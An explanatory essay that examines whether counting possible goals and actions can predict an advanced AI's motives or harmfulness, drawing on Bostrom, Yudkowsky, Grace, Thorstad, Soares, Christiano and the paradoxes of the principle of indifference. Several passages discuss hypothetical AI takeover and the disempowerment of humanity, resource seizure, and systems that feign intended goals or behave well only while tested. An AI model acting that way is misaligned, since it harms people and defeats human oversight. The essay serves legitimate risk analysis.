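# Would an AI's motives resemble ours, and are most of its possible actions harmless? Counting arguments in AI safety

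## The two questions and the terms they need

Counting arguments in AI safety are attempts to predict what a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) would want, or do, from the number of possibilities of each kind. They rest on the inference that because there are more possible Xs than Ys, an X is more likely than a Y. They are appealing because anyone can think about the range of machines that might exist, even before there is one to inspect.

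Two counting arguments seem to lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. The first is about goals. A machine could want any of an enormous number of things, and a human would want hardly any of them, so its motives will probably be unlike ours. The second is about the actions open to an agent, which is anything that chooses between courses of action. At any moment an agent could do an enormous number of things, and nearly all of them would hurt nobody. A kitchen robot can lift a spoon, face the window or hum, and few of its possible movements involve stabbing anyone. So a machine with an arbitrary goal will probably do no harm.

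The two counts are compatible. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a machine's goal is one of 1,000 equally likely goals, of which one is human, and its next action is one of 1,000 equally likely actions, of which one is harmful. There is then a 99.9% chance that its goal is nonhuman and a 99.9% chance that its next action is harmless. The chance that both are true is at least 99.8%.

But agents normally choose actions because of what they want, not at random. If each of the 999 alien goals gave the machine a decisive reason to take the one harmful action, harm would be nearly certain, even though the other 999 actions on the list are harmless. So there are two separate questions. Would an AI's motives resemble human ones? If not, would the actions that served those motives hurt anybody?

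### Goals, optimisers and the word "most"

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. If a man works overtime to pay for a flight to see his daughter, the visit is his final goal and the overtime pay is an instrumental one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls final goals "terminal". It also cautions that real goals can be vague or qualitative, though researchers often model them as utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome.

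Goal space is the set of all the goals an agent could have. For a diner choosing among three dishes, each way of scoring the dishes is one possible goal, and the set of all such scorings is the diner's goal space. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow applies the same idea to all the ways the world could turn out, which he calls worlds. He represents an agent's desires by a function *D* that gives each world *W* a real number *D(W)*, which is higher the better that world satisfies the agent. With *N* worlds, a goal is a list of *N* numbers, or a point in *N*-dimensional space, and goal space is the set of all those points.

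That set is infinite. So is the set of possible minds, if Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, is right to treat every mind as a piece of software. The word "most" is hard to apply to infinite sets. Every whole number can be paired with its own tenfold (1 with 10, 2 with 20), so counting alone can't show that most whole numbers are not multiples of ten, even though that seems obvious. Gallow proves a similar result about goals. For any two actions whose expected consequences differ, infinitely many possible goals favour the first and infinitely many favour the second, so counting alone can't show which action most goals favour.

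A claim about "most" of a set needs a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each part of the set gets. Most of Canada is wilderness by area, but city and suburb by population. Someone who claims that most goals are alien also needs to choose a measure, and whether the claim is true can depend on that choice.

A random goal is one drawn from goal space with stated probabilities, as a way of modelling ignorance about what the goal is. Gallow's draw meets three conditions. Before the draw, every world has the same expected score, μ. The chance that a world scores at least *x* above μ equals the chance that it scores at least *x* below. Learning the scores of some worlds gives no information about the scores of the others. This last condition is strong, because it means that even two worlds that differ only in the position of a teaspoon get unrelated scores, unlike in most people's preferences.

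An optimiser searches among options and picks one that scores highest, or nearly highest, by some standard. A satnav that compares routes and displays the quickest is an optimiser, but a commuter who drives the usual way out of habit is not. An intelligent machine need not be an optimiser. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* points out that a programmer can write algorithms that select actions without searching over them and rating their consequences. Gallow likewise thinks it fair to ask why a machine could not play chess or direct air traffic without wanting anything, though he sets the question aside. The count of goals assumes a machine that already has a goal.

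### What is possible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes a space of all possible minds in which human minds form a "small and fairly tight cluster". The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because we are used to comparing people with other people. If their brains lay side by side, you might not be able to tell which was whose. An alien would be a product of evolution, and so might well share our interest in food, injury and offspring. An AI need not share any of these interests, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay in the Philippines, or to compute the digits of pi for ever.

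Bostrom calls the general claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. He allows for a few weak constraints. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a system that urgently wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself may not stay intelligent for long.

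Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on another day. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom can agree and still count him as intelligent, because the man might be a superb planner. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could be excellent at planning and lack the faculty needed to understand them. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not need it.

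*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence comes with values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This argument is about how minds come about, so it could change which minds we should expect, but it doesn't refute the claim that strange minds are possible.

Yudkowsky (2006), then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had already drawn a similar picture in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. His map of "mind design space" shows all humans in a tiny circle, inside a larger but still tiny circle that holds all biological life. The rest of the huge map is minds in general. He wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than you and a petunia. He was arguing against anthropomorphism, which is predicting what a thing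 will do by imagining oneself in its place. This works on other people because evolution gave all humans much the same mental machinery, but that is no reason to trust it for other kinds of minds.

### From possible to probable

Both the thesis and the map concern what could exist. Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about logical possibility, and that it does not follow that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they liked. Yudkowsky's map has the same limit. It shows how large the range of possible minds is, but not which of them AI developers will build. His chapter illustrates the difference with computer chips. No general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will multiply two numbers correctly, yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they deliberately use designs they understand. These chips are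 reliable even though a vast number of other possible chips cannot multiply.

An argument that alien goals are probable, not just possible, needs a further premise, and writers have supplied quite different ones. The bluntest treats an AI's mind as a random draw. In a dialogue quoted in *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalled Anna Salamon arguing to him that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds has almost no chance of being friendly to humans. Goertzel regarded this as the Singularity Institute's standard argument. He replied that it was irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build a random mind.

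Bostrom offers a different kind of premise: he thinks it would be *easier* to build an AI that counts sand than one with a human-like set of values. If he is right, alien goals are more likely, but this is a claim about engineering and doesn't depend on how many alien goals there are. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are drawn at random, but concedes that a machine we train for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the many alternatives.

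*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the most modest version of the argument. It uses the orthogonality thesis to mean only that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. If most possible final goals would lead an agent to pursue some instrumental goal, then developers should not be *extremely* confident, before they deploy a system, that it won't pursue that instrumental goal. This is much easier to defend than the claim that a system's final goal is drawn at random. It is also much weaker, because it limits how confident developers should be but does not estimate the risk.

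### The claim that would join the two counts

If an AI could want almost anything, it might seem that nobody could predict what it would do. Bostrom disagrees, and his reason is a second thesis, instrumental convergence: "there are some instrumental goals likely to be pursued by almost any intelligent agent". The idea is that certain things are useful whatever you finally want. He discusses five of them:

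- staying in existence
- keeping one's present final goals
- becoming more intelligent
- having better technology
- acquiring resources

A machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi has a use for more computers, and one whose only goal is to make paperclips has a use for more metal. According to Bostrom, both would also have a reason, in many situations, to remove threats to themselves, and those threats might include humans.

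This thesis bears on the apparent conflict between the counts. If it holds, machines whose goals are alien to us and very different from each other still share a reason to choose from the same small group of actions, some of which harm humans. The many harmless alternatives would then matter much less. The thesis is also partly a counting claim, since "almost any" agent, like "most" goals, has no definite meaning without a measure.

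### The form of a counting argument

Written out in general, a counting argument has three lines.

1. **The set.** These are all the possible cases.
2. **The share.** By some measure, cases with property *P* make up most of the set.
3. **The step from share to probability.** So the actual case probably has property *P*.

Filled in for goals, it becomes:

1. Goal space contains every final goal that a capable AI could have.
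2. Goals unlike human goals make up nearly all of that space.
3. So the AI that somebody actually builds will probably have goals unlike human goals.

And for actions:

1. The set contains every action open to the AI at a given moment.
2. Harmless actions make up nearly all of that set.
3. So the action that the AI actually takes will probably be harmless.

The orthogonality thesis supports the first line of the argument about goals, and the mind-space picture makes the second look plausible, but neither supports the third. Joe Carlsmith is unusually open about this in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. He uses "strict counting argument" for a version that goes straight from the number of possible models to the model that training probably selects, as if training drew from a uniform distribution, in which each model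 has the same chance. He gives more weight to a version that does not make this inference. The inference may fail because the process that produces the actual case may heavily favour some possibilities. Newspapers, for example, are written in sentences even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish.

The second line is also imprecise. For goals, it matters which property is being counted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes different uses of the word "misaligned" among researchers. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, while Carlsmith applies the word to unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. "Unlike human goals" is a different property from either of these. No human has counting sand as their only final goal, but whether that goal is undesirable depends on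 what an agent would do to keep counting.

Counting actions requires deciding what counts as one action. If an agent has *n* possible actions and there is no reason to favour any of them, each gets a probability of 1/*n*. Gallow uses this as the benchmark when he asks whether rationality makes a particular choice more likely. But dividing "hum a tune" into a hundred actions, one per tune, raises the harmless share without making the machine any safer. A forecast of what an AI will do over months of work also needs some weighting of the situations it will meet. Gallow knows of no natural way to spread probability over the decisions an agent might face, though he thinks he has a very natural one for its desires.

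## When a goal unlike ours would be dangerous

Even if the counting argument about goals is sound, and a powerful AI will probably want something no human wants, that AI could still be harmless, just as a mind with human-like motives could be harmful.

| | Harmful to humans | Harmless to humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like motives** | A tyrant who wants glory and obedience | A friend who likes your company and wants you to be well |
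| **Alien motives** | A machine that wants to turn all available matter into paperclips | A machine that wants to put one strawberry on one plate and then stop |

A tyrant's motives are easy to understand, and plenty of people have had them. Other people usually keep such a person in check. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of gaps she sees in the argument that AI threatens human survival, Katja Grace observes that particularly evil humans mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests. She thinks incentives would probably work less well on more capable creatures. A machine with a tyrant's motives would closely resemble us, but it would be terrible to live under if nobody could stop it.

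The bottom row shows where the counting argument about goals is incomplete. Even if nearly every possible goal is unlike ours, we need a further argument to show that the AI we get will be more like the paperclip machine than the strawberry machine.

### What makes an alien goal dangerous

Grace imagines one agent who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Painting and carving both take energy, so if each project might fail for lack of it, the two agents are probably at odds, even though everything could be a red cube and neither agent dislikes the other. Humans also need energy, so we could come into conflict with either agent even if it were indifferent to us.

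The conflict depends partly on scope, because both agents want *all* things to be a certain way. An agent that wanted one red thing could paint a brick and stop. Scope also depends on how far a system will go for the same result. Grace gives the example of a thermostat. A simple one switches the heating on and off, and a smarter one might also control the windows. After a lot of refinement, the system might upgrade your house, buy research, influence your culture and build a vast mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees.

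The strawberry machine is harmless only if it stops once the strawberry is on the plate. If it maximised the probability that the strawberry is there, it could always add another camera or guard. But a useful machine need not behave like that. Grace points out that perfect maximisation is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it, and some may fall very far short. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules of the form "if X, then Y", which could do the job reliably without ever searching for strange new ways to make the house tidier.

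To be dangerous, a goal must also be one that more resources would help achieve. A machine whose only goal was never to state a falsehood could achieve it by keeping quiet, and would have little use for more resources. Such goals clearly exist, though people disagree about how common they are.

Grace argues that an agent has reason to alter the universe drastically only if it puts enough value on the distant future. In her example, a player who mainly wants to win a timed game of chess has no reason to use up the clock raising money for better chess-playing. People often have goals that are years away but rarely a hundred years away, so she suspects there may be limited commercial demand for machines with very long-term goals. She acknowledges that training for short-term goals might produce long-term ones anyway.

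Finally, how dangerous a goal is depends on what else the agent cares about. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Elsewhere in the paper, he illustrates the danger of a badly specified goal with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living human, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. Curing cancer is a human goal, but it is dangerous in this example because the machine gives no weight to anything else.

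### Is value fragile?

In a 2009 post on the fragility of value, Yudkowsky claimed that a machine with almost human values need not be nearly as good as one with exactly human values. He held that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are derived, reliably and in detail, from human morals and the standards by which we judge them.

If things go well, Yudkowsky expects a future full of beings who look nothing like us, trade goods we can't imagine and live lives we could never understand. He fears a dull future rather than a strange one, and he describes how leaving out a single human value could produce it. A mind with every human value except our dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that valued the feelings people enjoy, but not what those feelings are about, might feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery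 when it had done neither. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether this is possible. He thinks more than one omission would be this bad, but not every one.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored. An agent has to divide its time between trying new options and repeating the best one it has found. He claims that the "vast majority" of possible expected utility maximisers (agents that always choose what is best on average by their own standards) would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat their favourite option over and over. In his view, the human desire for a steady supply of novelty is just something evolution happened to produce.

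This is a counting claim. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that "vast majority" needs an appropriate measure, and suggested that it should give more weight to the kinds of mind that win evolutionary contests. Another complained that Yudkowsky had not properly defined his central claim, because he had not specified how to enumerate the possible utility functions. Yudkowsky did not supply a measure in the post. He also did not attempt a full defence, which he wrote would rely on about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts.

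Grace replies that his examples show that human value does not survive losing one of its parts entirely, which implies little about smaller errors. Human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, because a face with no nose hardly looks human. Yet systems that learn from photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. Grace found almost no blatantly abnormal faces on a website of computer-generated portraits. A person who writes down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now that machines learn from data.

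Grace also doubts that a small difference in values would be a catastrophe. Human values cover a range, since people would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, letting it determine the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other human determine it. She finds it hard even to describe a near miss that would be disastrous. She suggests that the AI might value satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy, or that it might see how little we do to change the world, conclude that we like things as they are, and crush any attempt to improve them.

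Grace uses *d* for the size of the difference between an AI's goal and the intended one. A system that learns from a finite number of examples will not learn exactly what its developers intended, but more data makes *d* smaller, and humans also learn many of their values from examples. If learning from limited examples is the only source of error, she finds it plausible that *d* is very small. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal so that people will release it. Its real goal could be almost anything, so *d* would probably be too large for safety.

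The comparison with faces is a good reply to the missing-boredom example, but it is weaker evidence that machines will learn our values accurately. Anyone can look at generated portraits and see whether a nose is missing, but nobody can inspect a system's values that way. A portrait generator is also built to produce typical faces, whereas a machine that searched for the outcome it valued most might find one very unlike anything in its training, where even a small error in its values could matter a great deal.

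Even if Yudkowsky is right that good futures are a narrow target, we might still hit it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value we could achieve, at least without a serious, coordinated effort to do better. But it rejects the inference that very good futures are very unlikely, because people can hit a narrow target by aiming at it, as in Yudkowsky's example of computer chips.

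### How much misalignment would be catastrophic?

Thorstad asks how bad an AI's goals would have to be before it would disempower humanity. Some misaligned systems are obviously no threat. He imagines one that places slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. It is misaligned because its goal is undesirable, but this is no reason to expect it to take over the world.

He suggests two conditions that would be serious enough. The first is what he calls *catastrophic underweighting*, in which an agent sees some kinds of human disempowerment as significantly less bad than it should. The second is *rapid swamping*, in which an agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of success at it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity.

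Suppose an agent should count the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a million points. An agent that counts it as a loss of only ten points is underweighting it, and would disempower us to gain anything worth eleven points. Another agent counts the full million but also values each paperclip it makes at one point. If taking over the world would let it make two million more paperclips, they would outweigh the loss, so it has a reason to take over even though it gives our disempowerment the correct weight.

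Now suppose that each paperclip is worth half as much as the one before. The first is worth one point, the second half a point, the third a quarter, and so on. The total can never exceed two points, so the agent will never trade a million points for paperclips. The green-tea machine is harmless only if the total value of tea is limited in a similar way. If every cup added the same amount of value, enough cups could outweigh almost anything.

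Thorstad argues that predictions of disaster need something as strong as underweighting or swamping, which evidence of ordinary misalignment does not establish. He accepts that training can produce faulty goals. For instance, one agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he says that no existing example comes close to the required degree, and that many involve very simple systems. He also sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent machine would understand its instructions as crudely as the one in Russell's example. When he asked the language model GPT-4o about the cancer case, its answer was that it would not infect anyone, though a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

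This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers catastrophe directly from misalignment, but it is less reassuring about future systems. An agent in a simple game could not have disempowered humanity whatever its goal, so its mistakes don't show how large a powerful system's mistakes might be.

### Would a little concern for humans be enough?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a powerful AI that was truly indifferent to humans would kill us without any malice. It could use the energy in living things. The sun has far more energy, but the AI could take both, and if it enclosed the sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. Humans who had just built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a rival. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to get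 rid of us than to guard against that.

Soares compares us to horses. Their numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and those that remain are here because some people like having them around. An AI that liked having humans around would spare us too. But Soares believes that making an AI care about us even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as fully aligning it.

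The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments. He agreed that an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people, but he put the chance at about 50%, not 99%. His main argument was that an AI would lose little by sparing us. He guessed that killing us would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of the loss from sparing us would come from delay, since industrialising as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by more like a month than a year.

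When so few resources are needed, even a very weak preference could decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that human societies would spend much more than that on many things, including preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that we are fairly sure don't exist. He expected an AI's preferences to be messy too, and could not see how anyone could be confident that they would include no concern at all for the civilisation that created it. Another commenter answered Soares's worry about a rival superintelligence by arguing that assigning several superintelligent police to every human would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

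Christiano still thought the danger was grave, but mostly for reasons other than indifference. AIs at war with each other might seize resources from humans to win. A relatively weak AI might have to kill people, or threaten to, to take over. An AI might also have preferences that conflict with our survival, such as a wish to turn the Earth into a giant data centre, a dislike of humans or an unwillingness to wait. Impatience complicates Grace's point about time horizons, because an impatient AI has less reason to plan for the conquest of distant galaxies but may also be unwilling to accept a month's delay for our sake.

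Soares answered that he had meant to show only what a completely indifferent AI would do. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expected it to build an improved imitation of us, which he counted as killing us. People who decided to preserve the natural environment might similarly change it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals.

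So the two of them mostly disagree about what an AI with a slight concern would care about. In a related exchange, Christiano argued that when people try to help a creature and find that it hates this, they normally try something else, and that they don't need a perfect theory of its interests to avoid murdering it. Soares replied that few of the many ways to care about weaker beings' preferences would turn out well for us. But he said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with random goals would keep existing humans around and change them to suit itself, rather than kill them.

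All the probabilities in this dispute are guesses. One commenter first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over, and later lowered the estimate to about 20%. The question also matters more to some people than to others. The survival of a few humans on an asteroid would matter a great deal to those humans but little to Soares, because he cares most about what happens to the rest of the universe.

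### Are goals unlimited by default?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that it is circular to claim that nearly all possible goals would be disastrous if a powerful enough machine pursued them. Someone could accept all the distinctions above and still make this claim.

His opponent in an online discussion defended the claim by appealing to past failures. Whenever people had spelled out a goal for a superintelligent machine in detail, the opponent said, the goal had turned out very likely to lead to catastrophe. They had tried hard to think of exceptions, but even "place this strawberry on that plate, then do nothing else" had not worked. The opponent concluded that the vast majority of possible goals would lead to disaster, but granted that later research on limited goals had made finding exceptions seem less hopeless.

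Ngo thought the failures showed only that nobody knows how to write the strawberry goal as a simple utility function that would be safe to give to a superintelligent maximiser. But nobody knows how to program *any* simple utility function into a general intelligence, so he didn't think this was a reason to expect unlimited goals rather than limited ones. Ngo is himself a general intelligence, and he can want to put a strawberry on a plate without causing a catastrophe. He accepted that unlimited, large-scale final goals give an agent reason to pursue things like resources. But he objected that his opponent assumed goals are unlimited by default, and then concluded that limited goals must be very hard to get.

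In one reply to the strawberry example, you wake up as a huge robot on another world. Its inhabitants have trained you until you are quicker and cleverer than any of them, and they order you to put a berry on a plate. You could easily kill them, take over their computer and rescue your friends on Earth, so you would not put the berry on the plate. If Ngo harmlessly puts a strawberry on a plate, that doesn't show his goals are limited. He might be harmless because he shares the values of the people around him, or because he isn't powerful enough to do anything more dramatic.

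This weakens Ngo's appeal to his own case, because a person with a small task always has larger wishes too. But the person in the robot is dangerous because of those same larger wishes. A machine that wanted only to put a berry on a plate would have no friends to rescue. The story therefore gives no reason to think a machine's goals would be unlimited by default, which is the assumption Ngo was questioning. His opponent did not think the argument was circular, but admitted that it might be and that there was a good chance Ngo was right.

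Ngo mentioned one possible way to avoid the circularity. According to coherence theorems, an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways will act as if it were maximising a utility function. If advanced machines tend to become more consistent, they may all become maximisers. Ngo said that critics had raised many objections to this use of the theorems and had received no replies. Grace has doubts about it too. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem and decides to value oranges and pears equally, but its preferences are still circular. Even a perfectly consistent agent can have a limited goal. The agent that values each paperclip half as much as the one before is maximising a utility function, but it would never give up a million points for more paperclips.

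## Why a larger number of possibilities need not mean a higher probability

Even if we knew exactly which goals are dangerous and could show that they make up most of the possible goals, we would still need a reason to think that the machine somebody builds will have one of them. The usual reason is the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour one over another. If you know only that a die has six faces, the principle gives each face a probability of one-sixth. Four of the faces show more than two, so the probability of rolling more than two is four-sixths.

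Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) gives a good motivation for the principle. Suppose a probability measures how much reason you have to believe something. If you had more reason to expect a five than a two, something would favour the five. So if nothing favours either, you have equal reason to expect each, and they should have equal probabilities.

Dice are an unusually easy case, though. The philosopher of science John Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that we make dice perfect cubes and roll them with vigour so that each face has an equal chance. If a cheat hides lead behind the one, the die still has six faces, but it will land on six far too often. Counting faces predicts the rolls only when the die and the throw give every face an equal chance. Anyone who counts possible goals to judge which ones an AI is likely to have needs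 some similar fact about how AIs come to have goals.

### The random chord

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem to which the principle of indifference gives three different answers. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. A chord is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord is longer than the triangle's sides.

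1. Choose the two ends at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The three corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end lands on the arc opposite that corner. The probability is 1/3.
2. Choose the distance from the centre at random. Draw a line from the centre to the edge, pick a point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the line there at right angles. A side of the triangle would cross the line exactly halfway along, and chords nearer the centre are longer. The probability is 1/2.
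3. Choose the midpoint at random. Every point inside the circle, except the centre, is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The chord is longer than a side only if its midpoint lies in a smaller circle, half as wide, around the same centre. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats the possibilities equally, but chords spread evenly over one feature are spread unevenly over another. For example, if their midpoints are spread evenly over the circle's area, only a quarter of them lie within half a radius of the centre, whereas an even spread over distance from the centre would put half of them there.

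You could get each of the three answers by experiment. If you spin a pointer twice to choose the ends, about a third of your chords will be long. If you throw straws at the circle from far away, about half of those that cross it will make long chords. If you cover the circle with molasses and use the spot where a fly lands as the midpoint, about a quarter should be long. The question has a definite answer once you specify the experiment, which the word "random" doesn't do.

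In 1973, the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that Bertrand's problem has a single answer. Bertrand had not mentioned the circle's size or position, so Jaynes argued that the answer should not depend on either, which led him to 1/2. But Alon Drory argued in 2015 that the same requirement can produce any of the three answers, depending on the physical procedure you have in mind. Nicholas Shackel argues in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that the paradox can be resolved in only two ways, either by showing that the problem has a unique answer, as Jaynes tried to do, or by distinguishing several problems that we have confused. He argues that the main attempt at the second, by Louis Marinoff, fails.

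Common sense can sometimes choose the right description. Huemer imagines that he has a playing card in his pocket and asks how likely it is to be the four of clubs. The obvious answer is 1/52, and nobody is tempted to say 1/6. You could reach 1/6 by reasoning that the card is a three, a four or something else, which gives fours a probability of 1/3, and that a four is either a club or not, which halves that probability.

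In another of his examples, Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed is between 50 and 100 miles per hour. If all durations are equally likely, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But to take less than an hour and a half, she must have averaged more than 66⅔ miles per hour, and if all speeds are equally likely, the probability of that is 2/3. Common sense doesn't help us choose between these answers, because duration and speed seem equally natural ways to describe a journey.

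### Three ways to count friendly goals

The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose a robot controls the front door of a block of flats, where every visitor is either a resident, who carries a key, or a burglar, who doesn't. The robot could want to admit everyone, nobody, only residents or only burglars. We'll call it friendly if it wants to admit only residents.

If we count by the outcome the robot wants, there are four possible goals and one is friendly, so the friendly share is 1/4.

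We could instead favour goals with short descriptions. Suppose a programmer writes "everyone" as 0, "nobody" as 10, "only residents" as 110 and "only burglars" as 111. If each extra digit halves a goal's probability, the four goals get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the friendly share is 1/8. This is a respectable way to favour simple hypotheses, and SE Gyges notes in *Counting Arguments and AI* that AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner, uses a similar rule. But the result depends on the code. If the programmer had written "only residents" as 0, the friendly share would have been 1/2.

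Finally, we could count the settings of the robot's neural network. A network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and this network has only one, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The network multiplies the weight by 1 if the visitor has a key and by 0 if not, and the door opens if the result is above zero. The robot therefore admits only residents if the weight is positive and nobody otherwise, so the friendly share is 1/2. But if an engineer gives the network a second adjustable number with the same range, and the network adds this same number to every visitor's result, the friendly share falls to 1/8.

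The goals and the burglars are the same throughout, but the friendly share has ranged from an eighth to a half because the description has changed.

### Huemer's restriction

Huemer proposes that we choose between descriptions by applying the principle of indifference to whatever comes first in the order of explanation. Causes come before their effects, earlier events before later ones, and the parts of a thing before the whole. Robert Smithson, who criticises the proposal, sets out two of Huemer's examples in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*.

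In the first, someone draws a marble from a bag in which every marble is red, blue or green. They make sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red, and off if it is blue or green. Counting the lamp's two possible states suggests that the probability of its being on is 1/2, but counting the marble's three possible colours suggests 1/3. Huemer's answer is 1/3, because the colour of the marble explains the state of the lamp.

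In the second, someone has built a conscious brain and put it in one of 4 million possible physical states. Of these, 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neither. If we count feelings, there are three possibilities, and the brain has a 1/3 chance of being in pain. If we count physical states, the chance is only 1/40. A brain is in pain because of its physical state, so Huemer's answer is 1/40.

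A machine's goals seem to depend on its network's weights, as pain depends on the brain. If so, under Huemer's rule, we would have to spread probability evenly over the weights, or over something that explains them, rather than over goals.

Starting with the weights would mean ignoring training, the process that sets them. Gyges points out that a very large untrained network produces either nothing or white noise. If we gave every setting of the weights the same probability, we should expect a useless machine, not a brilliant one with alien goals. But a real AI's weights depend on its training data, its training method and its developers' choices. If we followed Huemer's rule back to these causes, we would ask what goals different kinds of training produce. We already know something about that, so we would no longer treat the possibilities as equally likely.

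Smithson doubts that we can always use the rule to decide where to start. His main criticism concerns learning from experience, which Huemer designed the rule to explain. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows why this needs explaining. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens, each either black or white, and the first 100 we see are all black. If we give every possible pattern of colours equal probability, the chance that the other 900 are all black is less than 1 in 10^270. The next raven is as likely to be white as black, however many black ones we have seen.

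Huemer avoids this result by assuming that a process has some fixed but unknown chance of producing each outcome, and by spreading probability evenly over the possible values of that chance. After *i* black ravens in a row, the next is then black with probability (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2), which is 99% after 98 black ravens.

Gallow's random goals, which give every world an unrelated score, are like the ravens before Huemer's repair. If we learned that a machine gave low scores to a thousand worlds in which it poisoned somebody, we would have no reason to expect a low score for the next one. This may be a fair way to represent complete ignorance, but it rules out learning about a machine's goals from examples.

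Smithson argues that we still have to choose between descriptions even under Huemer's rule. A sceptic can suggest that ravens have had a fixed chance of being black until now, but that from now on the chance will be zero. Everything we have seen so far fits this suggestion as well as it fits Huemer's. The suggestion is silly for ravens, but less so for an AI that can tell when people are testing it, because it might behave well only until the tests are over.

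### Are friendly goals rare on every reasonable measure?

In an online debate in 2026, an essayist used Bertrand's chord to criticise counting arguments about AI. The essayist argued that classifying possible minds by their goals makes a simple map of something complicated, and may badly distort the proportions, much as the most familiar world maps make Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The essayist still thought that counting gave some reason to be uncertain about an AI's goals, but distrusted confident predictions by both optimists and pessimists.

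A critic replied that this only moves the problem from possible minds to the ways of spreading probability over them. Almost all of those ways give friendly minds a tiny share unless somebody puts in very specific information. Some of the possible settings of an enormous network's weights might produce a superintelligence, but the critic expected only a vanishingly small fraction of those superintelligences to be friendly.

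The door robot example supports the critic's argument. Half of the settings of the robot's one-weight network were friendly, but only because an engineer had designed the network to respond to keys and nothing else. That design contained information about what the residents wanted before anyone set the weight.

The essayist answered that a claim about "almost all" measures is also a count, of measures, and so has the same problem as the first count. This is correct but not very reassuring. The essayist thought some measures were less pessimistic than others, but did not describe one that made friendliness common without any information about humans.

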